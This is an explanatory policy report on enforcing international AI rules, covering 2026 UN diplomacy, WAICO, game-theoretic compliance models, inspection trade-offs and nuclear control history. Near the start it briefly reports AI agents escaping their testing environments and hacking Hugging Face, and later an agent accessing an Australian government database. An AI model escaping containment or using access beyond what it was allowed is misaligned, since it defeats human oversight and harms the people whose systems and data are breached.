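# Can national enforcement of international AI rules replace a global regulatory body?

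## The choice and where governments stand

Governments that agree on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) still have to decide who will enforce them on companies and state agencies. Under national enforcement, each state applies the agreed rules to the companies and agencies in its territory through its own laws, regulators and courts. The alternative is to give part of this work to an international body, which could be anything from a small office that collects incident reports to a regulator that can order a laboratory to switch off a model.

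The question moved up the diplomatic agenda in 2026. In July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In the UN General Assembly that September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the same week the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

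### Four functions and four arrangements

An effective international rule requires four functions: setting the rule and updating it as the technology changes, monitoring compliance, judging whether a breach has occurred, and punishing breaches. States can keep all four or give some away, which yields four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Setting and updating rules | Monitoring compliance | Judging breaches | Punishing them |
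|---|---|---|---|---|
| National enforcement alone | States, by agreement | Each state, at home | Each state's regulator and courts | Each state, against its own firms |
| National enforcement with states checking one another | States, by agreement | Each state at home; rivals from outside | Home courts for firms; every government for itself where a state is at fault | Home state against firms; other states by protest, sanctions or withdrawal |
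| National enforcement checked by an international inspectorate | States, by agreement | Each state at home, with international inspectors | Home courts for firms; inspectors report on states, and governments decide what follows | Home state against firms; other states by protest, sanctions or withdrawal |
| Supranational agency | The agency, within its founding treaty | The agency | The agency or its court | The agency, against firms or states |

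Suppose governments agree that no firm may begin a training run above a compute threshold (a set number of computing operations) until independent evaluators have approved its safety plan. A firm in country A then starts such a run without approval.

Under national enforcement alone, A's regulator has to notice a violation and A's courts have to act on it. Other governments know only what A chooses to tell them. That may be enough if A has its own reasons to want the rule followed, which it might, since a model that escapes control can do damage at home as well as abroad. It is much less reassuring if A's government privately wants its laboratory to beat its rivals.

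If states check one another, country B monitors country A with its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. If A breaches the agreement, B may eventually find out. The time between the start of a breach and its discovery by the other parties is the detection lag. A training run can end within months, so if the lag is long, B may discover the breach only after the run is over. With evidence, B can protest, cut off trade or leave the agreement, but because B is a competitor, A can dismiss the evidence as fabricated.

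An international inspectorate is a remedy for that last difficulty. Its staff enter A's data centres on terms A accepted beforehand, and they report to every party, including those without satellites. This is a form of verification, which means any way for one party to gain confidence that another is keeping an agreement. The inspectors cannot punish A or the laboratory, so punishment is left to governments.

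Only a supranational agency could override A's objection and order the laboratory to stop, or oblige all members to penalise A. Such an agency's decisions bind states or firms without each state having to consent to each one. The European Commission has such powers in competition law, where it fines companies directly. The Security Council can also bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Those five include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, so the Council is close to useless for punishing either of them.

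People who want an international agency for AI usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA is an inspectorate that checks nuclear material in states that have accepted its safeguards and reports breaches to the Security Council. It can penalise a government only by withdrawing its own help and membership privileges. National regulators license the reactors. So people who ask for "an IAEA for AI" and people who reject a global regulator may both want to leave punishment to states. They disagree about whether foreigners employed by an international body may inspect a laboratory or data centre, and about who has to believe what those inspectors report.

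### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty places duties on states and affects companies only through a series of steps, any of which can fail.

A government first signs a treaty to declare that it intends to join. A signatory must not undermine the treaty's purpose, but in most cases it is not yet bound by the treaty's terms. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and in many countries the legislature has to approve it. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it. Many treaties take effect only after a fixed number of countries have ratified them.

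Next, a parliament usually has to pass implementing legislation, which turns a treaty duty into a domestic legal duty on people and companies. Some constitutions give a ratified treaty direct force in domestic law, but a licensing system or criminal penalty will almost always need a statute. The implementing law names a regulator, which writes the detailed rules, collects reports, inspects companies and issues fines. A fined company can go to court, where a judge may uphold the fine, reduce it, or read the law more narrowly than the diplomats who drafted the treaty hoped.

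One AI agreement has recently completed the first part of this route. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. China's legislature has since ratified it, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a post on a personal page that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. Russia's government adopted the agreement by decree. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the decree, so it may conflate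 the two. It lists WAICO's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research and education projects. None of these tasks imposes a duty on firms, so a regulator or court would have little to apply.

States still have to sign and ratify the treaty that founds a supranational agency, but after that the agency's decisions can apply to companies without a new vote in each parliament. Supporters of such an agency value this feature, and opponents object to it.

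### Frontier models and the two countries that build most of them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing, as more capable ones are released. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips and more money than most companies can raise. Most of the companies that can raise it are American or Chinese, and Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* describes the two countries as the dominant players in AI development. Other countries also have developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

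This concentration both helps and hinders national enforcement. Two governments with working laws could cover most frontier AI development, whereas a climate agreement needs far more governments. But if either of the two does not act, other states cannot do so in its place, and a country harmed by an AI failure may have no authority where the failure began. An Australian regulator, for example, has authority over what OpenAI sells in Australia but not over how it trains a model in California. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

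### What governments and companies asked for in September 2026

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the American position to the Security Council on 23 September. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said Americans' representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and the other members should do the same for their own people. He listed evidence that his government was acting, including work with frontier laboratories on testing new models, clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities, and clarified guidance on existing law enforcement powers. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he said international cooperation should concentrate on sharing best practices.

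Kratsios had already said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at a summit in New Delhi in February, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. The White House's release, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), presents that rejection as part of the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty".

Kratsios was asking for something looser than national enforcement of international rules. He wanted each state to write its own rules as well as apply them, so a firm in Texas and a firm in Singapore might face quite different duties, and there would be no common standard to check them against. It is less clear whether he would also refuse an inspectorate without the power to punish. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports him saying that rapid progress was no reason to constrain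 the technology "with new global governance structures", a phrase broad enough to include such a body. But his government was discussing with China that same week a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, so it evidently does not object to every exchange of information.

Two days before Kratsios spoke, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal with 20 other leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. The first is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. The second is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The third is that UN member states "explore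 creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Measured against the four functions, this is a modest request. The institution would help set rules. It would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or only agreeing on methods for others to use. It would also convene governments when models reach a given level of capability. The text gives it no power to judge or punish breaches, and the leaders asked only that states explore the idea. The mandatory testing would need national law before any company had to comply. Kratsios's "globalist scheme of control" is a poor description of this proposal, but a standard-setting body with a role in verification would still be a new global structure, and he also rejected new global structures.

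The signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The President of the European Commission also signed. Neither the United States nor China signed.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, spoke at the same Council meeting as Kratsios. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, from dpa-AFX, quotes him calling on technology companies to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public" and attacking "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. In May he had backed a central role for the UN, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*.

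This position is the opposite of the American one on the role of the UN, but the two are closer on enforcement than the rhetoric suggests. In these reported remarks, Fu did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories or propose a body that could overrule a government. WAICO's stated purposes don't suggest either step. Foreign minister Wang Yi said it would promote AI that benefits people, help the countries of the Global South keep up, and support the UN, according to the Chinese readout in EIN Presswire's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). China has asked for more international institutions but, on this evidence, not for ones that would police its own firms.

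The heads of the two best-known American laboratories asked the Council for more than their government was willing to give. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common global standards for testing models, a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both sets of proposals.

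Amodei's proposal on verification comes closest to addressing whether enforcement should be national or global, since it would give states some way to inspect what others build. It doesn't specify whether states would do this themselves or employ an inspectorate. Neither man, in these accounts, asked for an agency with power to punish. Both run companies that such rules would bind, and a common standard would also bind their competitors, so their support is better evidence of what the industry thinks it could accept than of what is needed.

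### The UN's two new AI bodies

The UN already has two AI bodies, both created by a 2025 General Assembly resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research and publishes reports that must inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all member states discuss AI governance. Neither body can write binding rules, inspect companies, rule on breaches or punish anyone.

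They can still help with monitoring in a weak sense. The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack just as the General Assembly opened, giving governments without their own AI laboratories an account that didn't come from the company responsible. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. At present the panel depends largely on what others disclose.

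### Developments from October to December 2026

Nine more countries joined the Finnish-Norwegian group soon after its launch, and its immediate plans became more practical. Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October, after which Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in the meeting and that experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms. An incident-reporting pilot would cover only the part of monitoring that relies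 on firms and governments to disclose incidents themselves.

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a second appeal, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed it, along with ten firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The firms promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which counts seven companies, notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. A company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment, but no legal penalty unless a national law requires the same thing. Japan's prime minister,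 Sanae Takaichi, took part in the discussion and stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

China meanwhile kept recruiting for WAICO, which had 38 signatories by November. None of the first 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said his country would welcome the United States as a member, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics. They spoke mostly about access to technology and military uses of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

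On 24 November the Security Council discussed new technologies again in an open debate. Fu again asked governments to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, El-Balad's *الصين* reported. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Independent oversight implies at least an inspectorate, but he did not say who would run it or what it could do to a government that refused it access. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his successor will have to raise those questions with the two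 governments whose laboratories the overseers would most need to enter.

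## What models of cooperation say about who must enforce

Political scientists often study bargains between rivals as games that the same players repeat. They ask when each player does better by keeping its word, even though no authority can force it to. These models leave out a great deal, but they separate the need for punishment from the need for a central body to impose it.

### Two states that can race or hold back

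In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two states choose in every period between restraint and racing. If both hold back, each earns R. If both race, each earns P. If only one races, it earns T and its rival does worst of all. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. In a single period, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn P, although both would prefer R.

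Repetition helps sustain cooperation because a state that cheats today can lose its rival's restraint tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received a period later. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Suppose the rival discovers a breach after a detection lag of k periods, and restraint then ends for good.

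A state that never cheats earns R in every period, which adds up to

R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats earns T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint is the better choice as long as the rival discovers a breach within six periods. If T rises to 11 and the other values stay the same, the right-hand side becomes 8/10, and the rival must discover a breach within two periods, because 0.9^2 is 0.81 and 0.9^3 is about 0.73. If T exceeds 21, breaching is the better choice even if the rival discovers it after one period.

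These payoffs are illustrative and a period has no fixed length, so they can't be used to make forecasts about AI. They show that a large gain from moving first means others must notice the move sooner. Impatience has the same effect. If a government expects the race to end in a few years and d falls to 0.7, the original payoffs allow a detection lag of only one period.

The argument needs no central enforcer, because each state can punish the other by ending its own restraint, without anyone's permission. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a similar model and reach the same view. They suspect that the most effective enforcement may well be decentralised, for example when one country threatens trade measures against another that breaks a fisheries agreement. For this to work, the other side has to see the breach soon enough,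 and the cheat has to believe that a response will follow.

### Where the assumptions strain

The model assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A government that expects to win the race may not, and no enforcement arrangement will then persuade it to agree. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the same point about nuclear weapons, arguing that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to discuss how to enforce it.

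Most agreements also have more than two parties. If ten states agree to hold back and one cheats, the other nine cannot punish it by resuming the race without also harming one another. They could impose sanctions instead, but each would rather leave that to the others. Because the United States and China dominate frontier AI, it is closer to the two-player game than most problems are. Those two could punish a breach by a third country more easily than either could punish a breach by the other.

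Punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, which in the example loses 2, the difference between R and P, in every period without restraint. After a breach, both governments would gain by forgiving it, so a government that foresees this has less to fear from cheating. A shorter punishment is more credible, but it deters only breaches that are detected quickly. The table uses the original payoffs and assumes that both sides return to restraint when the punishment ends.

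| Periods before discovery | Shortest punishment that deters the breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods |
| 2 | 3 periods |
| 3 | 5 periods |
| 4 | 8 periods |
| 5 | 12 periods |
| 6 | 21 periods |

A government that finds breaches within one period can deter them by threatening a brief response, which is fairly believable. If it takes six periods to find them, it has to threaten 21 periods of a race that it doesn't want.

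Deterrence is harder when a cheat gains a lasting lead. If it earns W in each period after discovery, where W is larger than P, the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − W). With W = 2, the longest tolerable lag drops from six periods to three. With W = 3, the cheat does as well after discovery as it would have by keeping the agreement, so the threat of discovery no longer deters it.

Enforcement after an illegal AI training run may well come too late. A government can close the data centre, but the finished model is a file that staff can copy, and the laboratory's engineers will remember what they learned. A supranational agency that fined the firm afterwards would be acting just as late as a national regulator. The remedy is to require approval before the run starts, which either kind of authority could grant.

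Finally, the model assumes that nobody disputes a discovered breach. Washington accused Moscow of violating arms control treaties year after year, but Chayes and Chayes (1993) judge in *On Compliance* that all but one of the accusations were open to argument. No court could settle them unless both governments consented. Outsiders also could not always see the evidence. In the 1980s, a unit in the American Defense Department checked missile-defence tests against its own classified rules and found them lawful, often because of design limits that a foreign observer could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on such terms.

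Uncertain evidence makes permanent punishment dangerous. If each period carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm permanently ends restraint, an agreement that nobody breaks has only about a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 periods. Sensible governments would therefore ask questions and wait for more evidence. Waiting lengthens the lag before punishment, which helps guilty states as well as innocent ones.

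### Do states break agreements on purpose?

How much punishment an agreement needs depends on why states break agreements. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes thought most breaches were not deliberate. They blamed ambiguous treaty language, governments that lacked the money or skill to comply, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, which sanctions would not have provided.

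On this view, often called the managerial school, an agreement needs clear rules, technical assistance, open reporting and a forum for disputes. Its proponents consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also do not think compliance has to be perfect. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits on American motorways, where the average driver may go ten miles an hour too fast and the police mostly tolerate it.

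That comparison works for rules where small breaches do little harm. A rule against training one especially dangerous model is different, because a single serious breach could defeat its purpose. Chayes and Chayes expect parties to demand stricter compliance when security is at stake, although they found tolerance there too. The one breach they call clear was the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border although a treaty required it to be on the country's periphery. Resolving that breach took more than patience, but it did not require a permanent end to restraint. The United States kept the treaty in force and tied future arms agreements to the radar until Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

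Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that formal punishment is rare, but they object to the conclusion that punishment is unimportant. Their analogy is a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no increase. She may have missed that the orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments similarly choose how demanding their treaties are, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to be broken.

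They therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries would each set tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty, and the discount factor is 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even with the threat of permanent retaliation, the deepest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 percent. With a deeper cut, a country would gain more from cheating than it would lose from retaliation. The punishment must at least cancel out the gain from cheating, so retaliation in kind may be too little.

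The historical record gives Downs and colleagues some support. Early Soviet-American arms agreements left room for much of what both sides already planned, and most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade rules did become much more demanding, but their enforcement also became stronger. Downs and colleagues still have to explain the deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War, which came without provisions for punishment. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline. That may be right, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because they could explain any deep treaty that held without enforcement by saying that its parties had come to want the cuts anyway.

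Neither side settled the matter. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they assume a general tendency to comply because the assumption is useful. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement together. Simmons noted in a review of the field that later researchers cared less about such labels and tested particular mechanisms with better data.

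The dispute matters for AI because compliance with easy rules is poor evidence that firms would comply with hard ones. Firms that already publish safety plans would lose little if they were required to do so, and national regulators could probably secure good compliance. A rule that stops a laboratory from training a more capable model than its rival's would require a real sacrifice. Governments could infer almost nothing about whether firms would obey that limit from high compliance with the publishing requirement.

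### What an organisation can add

If states can punish one another, they need a reason to fund an international organisation. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify two properties that states acting separately cannot easily supply. Centralisation gives members a single place for shared tasks, and independence lets the organisation act at some distance from any one government. Independence could make an inspectorate's evidence harder to dismiss than a rival state's.

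The World Trade Organization (WTO) judges whether a country has broken trade rules but leaves punishment to the injured country, which raises its own tariffs. Under the older system, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. The WTO's founders changed this so that rulings and permission to retaliate took effect unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted such demanding trade rules without this change. So even people who want states to keep the power to punish have a reason to give an international body the power to judge.

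States may also prefer a weaker body. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, find that informal groups appeal to governments that want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weak enforcement. The Finnish-Norwegian group of leaders, with its online meetings and proposed pilot scheme, offers some of these. Governments give up very little by joining, so the group can recruit members easily, but membership is weak evidence that a government would accept a binding limit.

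Somebody also has to notice breaches. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argues that who does so depends on whether the victims can easily detect a breach and whether their own government shares their interest in exposing it. An exporter shut out of a foreign market learns of it at once, and its government will often take up the complaint. Victims of political repression also know what has happened to them, but their own government is the offender, so they turn to campaigning groups. Secret nuclear work has no victim who notices it at the time, and South Africa kept its own out of public view for two decades.

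Some breaches of AI rules would have victims who could report them, and others would not. A company whose servers are attacked has good reason to notice, as Hugging Face did in July. An unapproved training run hurts nobody while it is under way, so no victim will report it, and the case for regular inspection is stronger. One obstacle, which Dai raises in the context of human rights, is that a government voting for a treaty body to monitor others is also voting to be monitored itself.

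### Inspection that reveals too much

More inspection is an obvious answer to a long detection lag. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse it. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to catch it. An attempt to arm succeeds in any period with probability p. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability q. The would-be armer pays a cost c for each attempt. Let S be the value that a deal saves the two sides by sparing them an arms race or war, and let G be what the armer gains if it succeeds, compared with what it would receive after being caught. If the monitor relies on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when

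d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c.

The left side is the most that the armer can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and c = 0.5, if an attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, the monitor must detect about 15 percent of failed attempts for the deal to hold. If the chance of success doubles to 40 percent, the monitor must detect about 87 percent. A technology that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs far closer monitoring. A technology that resembles a civilian product also needs far closer monitoring, because the same spying detects fewer breaches.

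The monitored state can raise the detection rate by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitor would see arming in time to respond as it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

Real inspectors may also see weak defences, unrelated weapons or the layout of a site that their government might later attack. A deal has to reveal enough to reassure the monitor without endangering the inspected state. If the inspections needed to reassure the monitor would also give it an advantage worth exploiting, no level of openness can meet both requirements. Iraq obstructed intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because its leaders believed the United States would use what inspectors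 learned to overthrow them.

Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in three settings, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races they studied, not how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented. Their model also assumes that the monitor sometimes misses a breach but never raises a false alarm, which makes deals look somewhat safer than they would be if the evidence could be disputed.

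By their criteria, an AI data centre is hard to inspect. The same chips can train prohibited and permitted models, so a building's outward appearance reveals little about which kind is being trained there. The building may hold model files, training methods, customers' data and perhaps work for a military client, all valuable to a rival laboratory or government. Private ownership makes inspection easier if a site is unrelated to national security, but governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter.

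This gives national enforcement an advantage, because a home regulator can examine a laboratory closely without handing its secrets to a competitor. Other countries would find an international inspectorate more credible, but governments would be more reluctant to let it in, since any of its staff might be working for a rival's intelligence service.

Engineers are trying to reduce the trade-off between verification and confidentiality. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checks that would confirm how a developer used its chips while keeping its models, data and code confidential. Many of the necessary devices have yet to be built or properly tested. If they worked, they would strengthen the case both for states checking one another and for an inspectorate, because both depend on getting reliable information from sites that hold secrets.

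### When a government must police its own champion

In the games so far, each state decides whether to cheat. In AI, a firm usually trains the model, and its government promises to control the firm. Chayes and Chayes note that many modern treaties work this way, such as pollution treaties, which bind governments but are really aimed at power stations and drivers.

A firm will obey a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the firm would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose an unapproved training run is worth $2 billion to a laboratory and the law sets a fine of $5 billion. The fine deters the run if the laboratory sees more than a 40 percent chance of having to pay. If the regulator has so few staff that the chance is 10 percent, the expected fine is $500 million, and the laboratory can still expect to gain $1.5 billion from the run.

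Its government may be content with that. Officials could regard the laboratory as a national champion, a firm whose success is also the country's, because it brings in tax revenue and keeps a military rival behind. The government can weaken enforcement without repealing any rules or ordering anyone to cheat, by leaving posts unfilled, accepting the firm's explanations and settling for a small penalty. From abroad this looks much like the incapacity that Chayes and Chayes describe, but an offer of technical assistance would not address the cause. Deliberately weak enforcement also lengthens the detection lag, since other states must first learn what the firm did and then work out that its regulator chose not to look.

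Downs and colleagues describe the same leniency in trade. Leaders know that an important industry will sometimes demand protection, so they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them give in when the pressure is strong. In fisheries, governments saw little point in making their own crews obey catch limits that other countries' crews were likely to ignore.

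Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter rules on large-scale AI because neither country wanted to fall behind. This evidence is about writing rules rather than enforcing them, but a regulator deciding whether to halt the country's leading laboratory would also face the argument that strictness could make the country fall behind. Reliable checks on the other country would weaken that argument, because officials could be strict at home without assuming that their competitor was being lax.

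The strongest reason in these models for giving some authority to a body outside the state is that a government may be lenient toward its national champion. An agency that could order a firm to stop would not depend on the home government's willingness to enforce the rules. But it would still need someone to carry out the order on that government's territory, and a government set on protecting its champion could refuse. An inspectorate that examined the national regulator's staffing, inspections and fines would have less power, but it could tell other states whether the regulator was enforcing the law. Downs and colleagues suggest instead admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules. Applying that test to the United States or China could exclude the laboratories that an AI agreement most needs to cover.

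## Nuclear agreements: ownership, inspection and mutual checking

Governments have considered three ways to control nuclear technology since 1945. An international authority could own the dangerous parts of the industry, international inspectors could check what each country does with its own plants, or rivals could inspect each other. These approaches involved different countries in different decades, so the comparison is rough, but few other technologies allow even a rough comparison.

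### The authority that would have owned the uranium

In January 1946 the American government asked a small group to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its experts, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The diplomat Dean Acheson oversaw the work, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

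The group first considered inspection and decided it would not be enough. If every country ran its own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, most of the steps towards a power station would also be steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its material. They would also have to understand the plants as well as the engineers who ran them did, and the group doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Each government would also suspect the others of preparing to break their promises, and would want to be ready itself.

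The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Ownership would make breaches much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once, and its rivals could seize plants too.

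Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the UN in June 1946. The report had relied on early warning and said little about penalties. Baruch added swift and certain punishment, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages, as the controls took effect. No government has since proposed as strong a supranational agency for a major technology.

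Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed almost the reverse. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each government would enforce the ban itself, by passing laws to punish anyone who broke it, with no outside check. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic international inspection of declared plants, which resembles what the IAEA does now, but the United States and its allies thought secret plants could too easily escape it.

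The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs during the transition and its know-how permanently. The Soviet Union also expected most members of the proposed authority to side with Washington. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics for the plan's failure. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

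Since nobody built the authority, its history is weak evidence of how well it would have worked, but better evidence of whether countries would consent to such a body. A country that is behind will not readily surrender its means of catching up to a body that it expects its rival to control. A plan that froze AI development while one country had the best models would meet the same objection.

Western Europe adopted a milder form of ownership in 1957. Under the Euratom Treaty, the European Community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants, employs its own inspectors and can penalise a company directly. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for breaking the rules on nuclear material. But companies keep the right to use the material. Military material is exempt, so the treaty did not stop France from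 building nuclear weapons. The members were also friendly, which made the bargain far easier than the one Baruch wanted.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA was founded in 1957 under a Statute that let it inspect a country's nuclear plants only if that country had agreed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made inspection a duty for most countries.

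The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

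The five recognised nuclear-weapon states gave up very little under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They may not pass weapons to others or help non-nuclear states to build them, but the treaty does not cap their own arsenals, set a deadline for disarming or require inspections. Each has let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants, from a list that the state itself draws up.

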